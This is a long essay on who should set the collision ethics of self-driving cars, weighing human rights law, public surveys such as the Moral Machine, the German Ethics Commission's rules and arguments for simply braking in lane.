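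The state's claim to this authority needs more support than the fact that companies lack it. Kirchmair finds that support in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that Article 2 forbids governments to kill and also requires them to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know about or ought to know about. One of the cases Kirchmair cites, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed people living beside it. Governments may allow road traffic despite its dangers, but they must regulate it, for example by limiting drivers' blood alcohol.

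Kirchmair concludes that governments should allow self-driving cars if they are safer, and should not leave dilemma cases to the industry. A government that sets no rule leaves the decision to private companies and is still responsible. A government that requires cars to save the larger group shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one, but forbidding this lets more people die than necessary. Choosing at random would also lead to more deaths in the long run.

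Article 2 is less clear about which rule a state should choose. It lists a few situations in which a government may use force that kills someone, such as defending a person against unlawful violence, and road accidents aren't among them. Kirchmair finds some guidance in *Finogenov v. Russia*, a case about the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped gas into the building to disable the hostage-takers, and many hostages died. The court accepted the use of gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. Collision rules also mainly involve chances of harm, so Kirchmair thinks the court might accept a rule that puts a few people at risk to protect more.

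The comparison is imperfect because, as Kirchmair admits, the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing when a car swerves towards them to spare somebody else. The court also found that Russia had violated Article 2 by planning the rescue and medical care badly. A government that put some people at risk to protect others would probably have to show that it had done everything practicable to reduce that risk.

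Kirchmair answers the worry about the pedestrian with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which road users choose a rule together without knowing whether they will end up in the larger group or the smaller one. Kirchmair expects them to protect the larger group. The veil is close to Harsanyi's equal chances, but Kirchmair uses it openly as a test of fairness, so the frequent rider can't object that the odds are wrong. The rider could still object to the conclusion, since Rawls didn't think people behind the veil would simply maximise average utility.

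Kirchmair concludes only that Article 2 arguably neither requires nor forbids cars to minimise deaths, though the duty to protect life may favour it, and that national governments probably have some freedom to decide. German legal scholars mostly reject any counting of lives, on constitutional grounds. The Convention therefore supports having some public rule more strongly than it supports a rule to minimise deaths.

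### A rule that software can follow

A government with full authority can still leave the choice to manufacturers if it writes the rule too loosely. A rule to "minimise harm" doesn't specify whether three broken legs are worse than a one in ten chance of death. Someone at the company has to put numbers on both before the trajectory planner can compare them, so two companies could obey the same law and build cars that would hit different people in the same situation.

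Kirchmair therefore wants lawmakers to put numbers in the law. Kirchmair, Leon Sütfeld and Joshua Bronson develop the idea in a later paper, which they presented at a seminar announced in SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). The paper's subtitle, *Keeping Safety and Ethics in the Public Domain*, describes the aim. A regulator could publish a scale that gives each injury a weight and require every planner to use it.

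It would be difficult for the state to set one rule well. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo that calls for precise rules that also leave engineers room to find good technical solutions. He complains that the book says too little about how to achieve both. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, also points out that cars detect some people less reliably than others. Children, for example, are harder for sensors to pick up because they are small. A car can therefore be more dangerous to some people than to others even if the law gives them equal weight, so a regulator would have to test how well cars detect people as well as check the numbers in their software.

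### Paternalism

The ethics commission that advised the German government on automated driving in 2017 warned that the state would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner" if it prescribed the correct ethical choice in life-and-death situations (quoted in Bracanović).

Paternalism usually means restricting people for their own good. A rule that stops you from shifting danger onto a pedestrian restricts you for the pedestrian's good, and even people who dislike government interference generally accept such laws. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill, one of the strongest critics of paternalism, accepted that society may use force against its members to prevent harm to others. A rule that solves a prisoner's dilemma isn't paternalistic either. People who vote for a limit on fishing may each want to catch more fish, but they accept the limit because it applies to everyone else too.

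The charge does hold when a strict rule stops an adult travelling alone from accepting extra risk to spare a stranger. Gogoll and Müller's argument gives no reason to forbid this, because the trap they describe comes from people giving their own lives extra weight, not less. The argument therefore supports a limit on selfishness rather than one identical setting for everybody. Nyholm similarly suggests common limits for all cars, with some freedom within them for people who sincerely want to be more altruistic than the rule requires.

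### Lost moral autonomy

Bracanović also objects that a mandatory setting takes away people's capacity to make an ethical decision in the situations where it matters most. A ceiling doesn't fully answer this objection. If the state prescribes what the car does and the software carries it out, nobody in the car is acting morally. Bracanović suggests that such a setting negates ethics and shouldn't be called an ethics setting.

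Even with a personal setting, passengers make their decision before any emergency. A mandatory setting takes that decision away, which is a real loss for someone with firm convictions. But people already accept comparable losses in traffic. A skilled driver may judge that a higher speed is safe on an empty street but still has to obey the limit, and few would say that speed limits take away a driver's conscience. The driver can still argue that the limit is wrong and vote for someone who will change it.

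### Legitimacy without agreement

People who vote on a collision rule will disagree, partly out of self-interest but also because their moral views differ. One person may think a car should save as many people as possible, another that it should never turn towards someone who was safe. Hübner and White describe a widely held liberal principle that the state shouldn't impose a rule which some members of society could reasonably reject. If the principle excludes every law based on a contested moral view, perhaps no collision rule can satisfy it.

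Bracanović doubts that voting solves this, because winning a vote on collision rules wouldn't prove the majority right, just as winning a referendum on abortion or capital punishment doesn't. That is true, but a legislature only needs to show that it was entitled to make the decision and that people have good reason to comply. Political philosophers call this legitimacy and treat it as a separate question from whether the decision was the best one. Someone who lost a vote on the income tax may think the new rate unjust and still accept that the tax office has the right to collect it.

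The case for separating the two is especially strong where people need a common decision. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that laws deserve respect because people who disagree about justice still have to act together. They can't each live by their own rule on the road, since a pedestrian who rejects harm minimisation still has to share the road with cars that follow it. If the legislature waits for everyone to agree, somebody at a car company will decide in the meantime, with a much weaker claim to do so.

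People can accept a common rule without sharing a philosophy. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Héder proposes treating rules for self-driving cars as a social compromise that leaves people free to follow other ethical outlooks in the rest of their lives. A religious believer and a utilitarian might support the same rule for different reasons, even though each might have preferred another. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018) argues that public acceptance and moral justification are both necessary.

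For a rule to be legitimate, lawmakers have to debate it openly, apply it equally, respect basic rights and be able to repeal it if it works badly. Majority support alone doesn't make a rule legitimate. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Six in ten voters ride often and have a 0.7 chance of being the passenger, while the other four have a 0.2 chance. If the riders vote for their own safety, they will choose a rule that always saves the passenger. Their risk of dying falls to 0.3, and everyone else's rises to 0.8. The rule doesn't reduce deaths, because one person dies either way, and many of the children it endangers have no vote. A legislature can guard against this by forbidding cars to prioritise their occupants over people outside, as German and EU rules now do.

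## The case for following the public's moral judgements

Self-driving cars put everyone near a road at some risk, including people who never ride in one. On one view, the rules for these cars should therefore reflect what the public judges to be right. Paulo and Kirchmair defend a version of this view in their book on self-driving cars. As Hölzer explains, they want lawmakers to take account of both public morality and traditional moral theory, rather than simply copy opinion polls.

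### Surveys, votes and deliberation

Different ways of finding out what the public thinks can lead to different rules. Surveys are cheap and reach many people, but respondents usually answer alone and quickly, and nothing happens if they choose badly. A vote binds everyone, so people have more reason to take it seriously, though not much more reason to study the subject.

Structured deliberation is slower. Organisers pick a small group at random, let its members question experts and argue with each other, and then ask them for a recommendation. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends deliberating on abortion law before the country voted on it in 2018.

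Nearly all the evidence about collision rules comes from surveys. One of the earliest, which Lin cites, was Robohub's 2014 poll of its readers, in which 44% said passengers should decide and 33% said lawmakers should. Readers of a robotics site who choose to answer a poll aren't a representative sample of the public, and even among them no option won a majority.

### Approving of a car and buying it

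Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the 2016 paper in which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, about 23% approved.

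People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to minimise deaths. In another survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy different cars, from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for this kind of car and 50 for one that always protects its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people, but only 33 as a car to buy.

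Gogoll and Müller want the state to solve the prisoner's dilemma that this conflict creates, but most participants in the study by Bonnefon and his colleagues didn't. When asked whether the law should enforce the sacrifice, their average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario, even when the car would save ten people. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

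A lawmaker who wanted to follow these people would have to choose among their answers. They thought cars that minimise deaths were the most moral, but they opposed a law requiring them and preferred to buy other cars. Their answer about the law is partly a moral judgement too, about what a government may impose on people, so a lawmaker who followed only the first answer and dismissed the rest as selfishness would be ignoring some of their moral views.

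The answers about buying are a weaker guide to what people will do. In 2015 the public couldn't buy a driverless car, and Bonnefon and his colleagues warned that opinions on such a new subject might not last. Many people now ride in robotaxis, though few of them can know how the software weighs their safety against a pedestrian's. Riders may therefore care less about this weighing than the surveys suggest, though an announced rule to sacrifice passengers might still put some of them off.

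### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions about dilemma cases from millions of people in 233 countries and territories, through a website in ten languages. Each case showed a car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors chose which it should do. The cases varied in nine ways: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether those at risk were inside the car, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

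The researchers used conjoint analysis, a way of estimating how much each feature affects a choice when several features vary at once. Each feature's score was the probability that users spared characters with that feature minus the probability that they spared characters with its opposite. If users spared young characters 75% of the time and old ones 25% of the time, youth would score 0.5. The highest scores were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

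These scores are averages across users, not shares of the population, so the same score can reflect different patterns of opinion. A score of 0.5 for youth could mean that every user spares the young three-quarters of the time, because other features sometimes matter more, or that half the users always spare the young and the other half ignore age. A law favouring the young might be popular if everyone leans that way, but it would be bitterly contested if half the public rejects the idea on principle.

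### When people can choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had no direct way to say that a feature shouldn't count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of offering that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. Roughly half had to choose which group a car should save, while the rest could also say that it should treat both groups equally.

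Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but among those who were also offered equal treatment as an option, 97.9% chose it. The apparent consensus for saving women came almost entirely from people who would rather have ignored gender. In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, while the other also considered personal traits such as age and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal traits.

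In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording because the options that favoured a group mentioned killing, but the option of equal treatment didn't. They pointed out that a car that treats people equally could also be said to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a study that gave 843 Americans the extra option of having the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering a given trait. Large majorities wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

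The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after making 13 decisions, used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The middle of the scale meant equal treatment, and it was the most common answer for gender, fitness, status, and whether someone was a passenger or a pedestrian, but not for number of lives, age or obeying the law. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier decisions, which may have kept some people close to answers they had been forced to give.

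"Equal treatment" also doesn't specify what a car should do. If it must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring gender still leaves both options open. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced the vague option with three definite ones: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They asked 102 people nine questions each. When staying on course was the impartial option, people chose it 76% of the time, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating.

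Impartiality remained popular for gender (90%) and status (74%) but not for age. These are the shares who declined to favour either the young or the old under three wordings:

| Study | Impartial option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat children and elderly people equally | 77% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide without considering age | 61% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41% |

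The samples differ, and the last one is small, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, a government could probably get public support for either answer by choosing how to word the question.

Answers about random choice vary even more. In 2021, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues surveyed 516 Australians for *People’s Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*. One option, called the "Objective Decision System", made the choice at random, and it was the most popular answer in five of six dilemmas. When the car had to kill either its passenger or a bystander, about 55% left it to chance, 30% sacrificed the passenger and 15% the bystander. In the remaining dilemma, the car could seriously injure a motorcyclist instead of killing anyone, and most of those who didn't leave it to chance chose to injure the motorcyclist.

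*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) called the option "random choice", and fewer than one in ten people in Britain or Japan picked it. It asked which car people would buy, which may explain part of the difference, but the wording may also matter, because "objective" sounds better than "random".

### A disputed figure

Support for saving the larger group seems more robust, and Paulo and Kirchmair treat it as perhaps the most important finding in their book. They report that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's work wanted to save as many lives as possible, even when they could choose equal treatment instead, and that only 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplement to the second study and concluded that Paulo and Kirchmair had probably swapped the two figures, which would mean that most people preferred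 equal treatment to saving the most lives.

Hölzer is probably wrong. Awad and colleagues note in their reply that saving many or few was the only question on which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer. They also compared the supplementary tables for the two studies and found that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions when the wording changed. Takaguchi and colleagues put support for treating the groups equally at about 40%. If that figure comes from the first study, a fall to 17.9% would be about 22 points, which is within that range.

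If Hölzer's reading is correct, support for equal treatment doubled to 81.6%. But Bigman and Gray wrote that the second study's results differed substantially from the first's only on the question of obeying the law.

A majority of 81.6% for saving more people doesn't settle every case in which the numbers differ, because Bigman and Gray asked about number separately from the other features. Someone who wants a car to save five people instead of one may change their mind on learning that the one is uninvolved and sitting in a café.

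### Mandated and chosen settings

Takaguchi and colleagues also studied whether one compulsory rule would put buyers off. They surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan about cars that save the most people, always save pedestrians or always save occupants. If all cars had to follow one rule, 55% of British respondents wanted them to save the most people, and 55% of Japanese respondents wanted them to save pedestrians. This fits the Moral Machine results, in which people from a group of countries including Japan cared less about how many people were saved and more about saving pedestrians.

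Earlier in the survey, the researchers had asked which car people would buy, first for themselves and then with a young family member in mind:

| Choice | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Car that saves the most people | 46% | 25% |
| Car that saves pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
| Car that saves occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Car that saves occupants, if the family member often rides in it | 57% | 40% |
| Car that saves pedestrians, if the family member often walks | 50% | 74% |

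One sentence about a relative twice changed the most popular answer in Britain. People may hold sincere views about fairness but set them aside when they imagine someone they love in the road or in the car.

Before the researchers described any specific collision rules, 74% of British respondents and 82% of Japanese respondents said they would probably buy a driverless car. Far fewer would buy one if every car had to follow the same rule. The most acceptable rule in Britain was saving occupants, under which 47% would buy, and in Japan it was saving pedestrians, under which 60% would. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting owners choose their cars' ethics settings would put the most driverless cars on the road, and so might save the most lives even if many owners chose selfishly.

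The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. People gave those first answers after the researchers had mentioned that cars would need programming for collisions, but before they had described rules that save some people and not others. Those descriptions may have caused some of the later reluctance, and in that case it would remain even if people could choose the setting. The researchers also didn't ask how likely people would be to buy a car if everyone could choose.

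They can point out that 77% of people in Britain and 79% in Japan would buy a car under at least one of the three compulsory rules. But someone who would buy a car if all cars had to protect pedestrians might not want one if the neighbours could set theirs to protect themselves.

The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of cars with different rules and prices, from £15,000 to £23,000. British respondents disliked switching from a rule that saves the most people to one that saves pedestrians as much as they disliked a price increase of £10,700. Japanese respondents liked the same switch as much as a discount of £4,180. These are large sums for a difference that most owners would never notice, so they probably measure moral approval better than they predict sales.

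Takaguchi and colleagues also suggest changing the policy over time. A government could let people choose while driverless cars are new, then require the cars to save the most people once they have replaced nearly all others. By then, people who disliked the rule could no longer respond by driving themselves.

### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Most of these surveys describe crashes in which deaths are certain, while a trajectory planner mostly distributes small risks. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) studied how people would distribute such risks. They showed 1,807 Germans a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right. Moving closer to a vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a crash.

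The middle is the safest position for the passenger, but another position may lead to fewer deaths. Suppose you are alone in a self-driving car, with five people in the car on your left and one in the car on your right. In the middle, you have a one in a million chance of hitting each car, so your own risk is two in a million and the expected number of deaths is 6 + 2 = 8 per million journeys. If your car moves right, the chance of hitting the car on the left might fall to 0.58 in a million, while the chance of hitting the car on the right rises to 1.73 in a million. This raises your own risk to 2.31 in a million but lowers expected deaths to about 6.9 per million journeys.

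Krügel and Uhl's participants made this kind of trade, moving the car away from the fuller vehicle by about two steps on a 99-step scale for each extra passenger in it. They moved it about as far when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car as when it was empty. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly said that the middle was safest for them, so most participants probably knew that they were accepting extra risk. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it.

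These results make the conflict between approving of a car and buying it look less severe. Many people who would refuse certain death for strangers will accept a little more risk for them, and a car makes choices about small risks far more often than choices about certain death. But the participants only imagined the danger. More than half of the 4,104 participants also failed at least one of two comprehension questions, and those who remained may not represent the German public.

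Krügel and Uhl suggest that engineers could build consensus by training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample. However, averaging people's judgements doesn't produce a consensus. If half the public wants the car on the far left and half on the far right, the average position is in the middle, which nobody wanted.

### Collective reflective equilibrium

The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane have proposed a method for using public judgements without simply obeying them. They call it collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It builds on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises both until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public and the aim is to justify a policy.

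In the method Hölzer describes, researchers collect public judgements and filter out those that reflect bias or a badly designed question, partly by giving people the option of equal treatment. They then compare the remaining judgements with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. The better a policy matches both, the stronger the case for it. Using both makes a policy less likely to rest on popular prejudice or on ideals that hardly anyone shares.

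Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker for unclear cases, such as whether cars should consider age. Moral Machine users favoured the young, but 61% of the people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to ignore age. Ethical theories also conflict. Kantian ethics requires equal respect for every person, so it forbids choosing victims by their personal traits. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, tends to favour the young because they have more years ahead. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age because human rights law prohibits discrimination, including age discrimination in most jurisdictions.

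Hölzer likes the tie-breaker but finds gaps in the method. Rawls wanted principles and judgements to be revised in light of each other, whereas Paulo and Kirchmair seem to add up the support from each side without saying how much each should count. Human rights may also add little new, because the theories already include the moral case against discrimination.

Public preference is least useful as a tie-breaker on the question Paulo and Kirchmair care about most, which is whether a car may kill one person to save several. Moral theories disagree about this, and Kirchmair reads the European Convention on Human Rights as arguably neither requiring nor forbidding it. The public's preference for saving more people then decides the matter, which gives a lot of power to whoever wrote the survey.

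A citizens' assembly could probably apply the method better than researchers can by comparing survey results with theories. Its members could hear the arguments, see how wording changes people's answers and revise their own judgements, which is much closer to what Rawls intended. But an assembly is small, and the experts who brief it can steer it. Its recommendation would still need approval from a legislature or the voters.

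### Popularity and justification

A popular rule can still be wrong. Even if nine in ten people wanted cars to hit a homeless person to spare a doctor, lawmakers should refuse to make that the rule. Hölzer reports that Bonnefon, who worked on the Moral Machine, has said the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to make policy.

Paulo and Kirchmair accept that popularity alone doesn't justify a rule, but they can still argue that a judgement many people reach independently is some evidence that there are good reasons for it. That argument fails when the answers share a source of error. A random survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and 40 million answers would reduce it almost to zero. But support for ignoring age differed by 36 points between the wordings in the table above, and collecting more answers doesn't correct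 an error caused by the wording.

Rafiee and colleagues would let surveys inform collision rules but leave the final programming to experts, though not to engineers or ethicists alone. Experts know more than the public about braking distances and injuries, but it is much less clear that anyone is an expert on how much risk a pedestrian should bear to protect a passenger. The people who bear the risk have a claim to be heard whether or not they are experts.

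### Whose answers count

None of the main surveys represents everyone whom self-driving cars put at risk. People chose to visit the Moral Machine, and too few Africans did for their countries to form their own cluster in the results. Bonnefon and his colleagues relied on Americans who do paid tasks online. In Takaguchi and colleagues' British sample, 64% were women and only 27% were known to be men. Researchers can reweight answers to correct for age and sex, but correcting for an interest in moral puzzles is harder. Children rarely take part, though they walk and cycle on the same roads.

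Even a perfect sample would not settle which public a car should follow. British and Japanese respondents preferred different rules, and in each country the winning rule had only about 55% support. A manufacturer could install different rules in different countries, since its cars must follow different traffic codes anyway. That would address the disagreement between countries but not the large minority in each.

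### Traits that cars can't detect

Hölzer, writing as an engineer, points out that current cars can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always tell how many people are in front of them. Many of the choices in the Moral Machine therefore couldn't be made by any car on the road.

This is a strong objection to turning Moral Machine scores into software, but it doesn't apply to everything the public wants. Most people in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and a car that can't recognise those traits already ignores them.

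The number of people is harder to deal with, because most people do want it to count. Suppose a car must hit either one person on its left or a shape on its right that is either one person or, with a 30% chance, two. The expected number on the right is 1.3, so a planner that minimises expected deaths would always steer left, though in 70% of such cases this would save no additional life. Respondents who say that a car should save five people instead of one haven't said whether they would accept that.

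Hölzer wants policymakers to rely on studies that reflect what cars can detect and do. Krügel and Uhl's task comes closer than the others, because a car on a busy road does have to decide how much room to leave on each side.

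## The case for never choosing between people

Whoever picks an ethics setting, whether a carmaker, a passenger, a legislature or the public, has to decide whose life the car should put first. Some people think nobody should decide this, so they want cars with no ethics setting.

Bracanović defends this view by comparing three designs. Bracanović assumes that a personal ethics setting would mostly be selfish, saving the car's passengers whatever the harm to others. A mandatory ethics setting would save as many people as possible, even by sacrificing the passengers. Bracanović argues that both do serious moral damage, and so favors the third design, a car with no ethics setting. The argument draws on both Kant and utilitarianism, so people in either of these rival traditions would have a reason to accept it.

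### Using people as means

Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In Bracanović's example, someone who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver to get it, but the driver agrees to this and earns a wage. If two people survive a plane crash on a desert island and one kills the other for food, the victim has not agreed to be used. Bracanović thinks a car that kills a pedestrian to save its passengers uses the pedestrian in the same way, whether the passenger or the state chose the car's rule. On this view, the killing would still be wrong if experts could freeze time before each crash and discuss whom to save, because nobody would have asked the people affected.

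The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the killer on the island needs the victim's body, while a car that swerves onto the pavement would save its passengers just as well if the pavement were empty. The pedestrian's death is a side effect. Kant's rule would clearly forbid a car to run someone over to slow itself down before it hit a truck, but few swerves use a person's body in this way.

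Bracanović's point about consent is stronger, since nobody on the pavement has agreed to face that danger. But someone in front of a braking car hasn't agreed to be hit either, so lack of consent alone can't determine which way the car should go.

### Fear of a public practice of sacrifice

Bracanović accepts that the mandatory setting would save more lives than having no setting, which in turn would save more than selfish settings. This gives utilitarians a reason to favor the mandatory setting, but they also take fear into account. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man who came in for tests and giving them his organs. Many utilitarians oppose this because people who heard of it would stay away from hospitals, and more of them might die.

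Bracanović compares the mandatory setting to the survival lottery, Harris's imagined scheme for killing randomly chosen people for their organs. The lottery stops doctors from favouring anyone, but people would still live in terror of being chosen. Bracanović thinks cars could be worse because almost everyone is near traffic every day, whereas killing someone for organs makes sense only if the tissue matches and several patients need different organs at the same time. If the software also considered health, jobs or criminal records, people would have reason to fear the officials who controlled it.

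The difficulty is that the fear and the number of lives at stake rise and fall together. Bracanović supposes for the sake of argument that cars without ethics settings would eliminate 80% of road deaths, and that ethics settings would eliminate the other 20%. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024. On those figures, refusing to use ethics settings would result in about 7,850 more deaths a year in the United States alone, and only enormous fear could outweigh that. If dilemma cases are very rare, refusing would result in few additional deaths, but people would also have little to fear. Bracanović suggests that they may still be more frightened than the odds justify, but doesn't try to measure this.

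Bracanović also points out that societies reject some ways of saving lives, such as torturing kidnappers, but this doesn't show that steering a car towards fewer people is one of them.

A car that keeps going also kills whoever happens to be in its path. The lottery is especially frightening because it can kill someone who was in no danger. That supports giving uninvolved people special protection, as Hübner and White proposed, but it is a much weaker reason against letting a car that is about to hit three people steer so that it hits only one of them.

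### The hijacked aircraft

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) also opposed sacrificing some people for others. Germany's transport minister had appointed the commission the year before, with Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's Constitutional Court, as chair. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its rules forbid cars to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting, which means weighing lives against one another to justify sacrificing fewer people to save more.

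Part of the reasoning comes from a case about terrorism, the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after an armed man circled a hijacked light aircraft over Frankfurt's banking district in 2003, parliament passed an aviation security law. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop the attack. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the court struck this provision down.

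One reason was that the constitution doesn't let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was the right to life together with human dignity. The court held that every life has equal value and that the state may not turn a person into a "mere object". Dignity doesn't depend on how long someone has left to live, so the state couldn't justify killing the passengers by arguing that they would soon die anyway. The court had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or to using force against the attackers themselves.

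Kirchmair thinks that hijackings help little in deciding what cars should do. A minister who orders a hijacked plane shot down orders the deaths of particular people already on board. A rule for cars affects strangers whom nobody has picked out, and it usually changes their chances of injury without making anyone's death certain. The ruling limits what the state may do, so it bears more directly on a mandatory ethics setting than on a carmaker's own design. The court also said that the state has a duty to protect every life, on the ground as well as on the plane.

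### Victims nobody has identified yet

Right after banning offsetting, the Commission's rules add that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Kirchmair quotes the report's explanation to show that the Commission's members could not agree on how these two statements fit together. One argument is that nobody knows who will be hurt when engineers write the software, so if a rule lowers the risk for every road user equally, even the person it eventually kills had a reason to want it. But the Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, because nobody has a duty to die for strangers.

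The condition that everyone must benefit equally is very strict. The rule to minimise deaths would clearly fail it in the earlier example, because frequent riders became much more likely to die. Most rules for dilemma cases would fail too, since people differ in how much they ride, walk and cycle. A looser condition, that everyone must gain something, would allow more rules but would still exclude the rule to minimise deaths.

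The members also disagreed about people already in immediate danger. The Commission thought a car might be allowed to steer so that it hit fewer of them, but that those who create traffic risks may never sacrifice an uninvolved party. The German law that followed in 2021 included the ban on judging people by their personal characteristics, but no general ban on offsetting victims against one another.

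### Whether dilemmas can be standardised

In another rule, the Commission states that genuine dilemmas depend on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behavior, so engineers can't write a standard answer that is beyond ethical dispute. The rule draws on German criminal law, whose scholars discussed trolley cases long before philosophers did. In 1915, Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time and will kill someone whichever way he steers. In 1951, Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a full passenger train and kills three workers. Neither scholar thought the man in his case should go to prison.

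The Commission accepts that a driver who kills one person to save others has broken the law but may not deserve blame. A court can judge the driver's blame afterwards, when it knows what happened and how little time the driver had. Programmers can't turn this leniency into an instruction for future crashes. Kirchmair agrees that the criminal cases are about whether to punish one person, which is a different question from how to program every car.

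This is a good argument against copying court decisions into software, but it doesn't show that a car can do without a standard. Braking in lane in every dilemma is itself a standard. It is about the simplest one possible, and it leaves out most of the details that the Commission says are important.

### Hölzer's case for braking

In his review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book, Hölzer argues that even someone who thinks the number of people at risk should count might want a car to brake and stay in its lane, because the car can't predict well enough what a swerve would do. He discloses that he works at Mercedes-Benz, but says he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology and speaks only for himself. A braking rule would suit a carmaker because it is easier to build and to defend in court than a rule about whom to hit, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

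Hölzer argues that a car on a real road should swerve only if it can reliably estimate the extra danger and knows that this danger is acceptable. Trolley cases assume that turning the vehicle will work, but other people, including some the sensors have missed, may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Until cars can handle these uncertainties, Hölzer wants them to brake by default. UN rules for lane-keeping systems likewise allow swerving only under strict conditions.

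How much the uncertainty matters depends on how risky braking is. Suppose braking leaves the person ahead with a 20% chance of serious injury. Swerving has a 5% chance of seriously injuring someone if the next lane is as clear as it looks, but an 80% chance if the sensors have missed a cyclist there. If *u* is the probability of a missed cyclist, the risk from swerving is 0.05(1 − *u*) + 0.80*u*, or 0.05 + 0.75*u*. This reaches 20% when *u* is 0.20, so swerving is safer if the chance of a missed cyclist is below 20%. If the risk from braking is only 8%, a 4% chance of a missed cyclist is enough to make braking as safe as swerving.

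Uncertainty is therefore a strong reason not to swerve when the expected gain is small, but a weak one when someone is likely to be badly hurt if the car only brakes. Braking is uncertain too, since the car may misjudge how slippery the road is or how quickly the driver behind will react.

Evasive action can go wrong. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a human test driver who reacted quickly because he expected a collision, and helped cause a different one. Waymo argued that its software can make safer decisions than a person who has to react without seeing everything around the car, because the software monitors every direction at all times. It didn't conclude that cars should avoid evasive action.

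Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a similar rule on different grounds. Lawlor argues from how people on the road share moral and legal responsibility that a car should not swerve to avoid someone unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if it is right to divert a trolley from five people to one. Hölzer similarly expects most dilemmas to begin with somebody breaking the law, and questions whether a car should weigh that person's life against the life of someone who was obeying it. This reasoning is persuasive if an adult has walked out against a red light, but less so for a small child, and it gives no reason to brake if the car's own mistake caused the emergency.

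### Whether dilemma cases arise at all

If cars never met dilemma cases, they wouldn't need a rule for them. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) reports that David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, has called the trolley problem a myth. The reason given is that, in theory, a self-driving car could never end up unable to prevent an accident.

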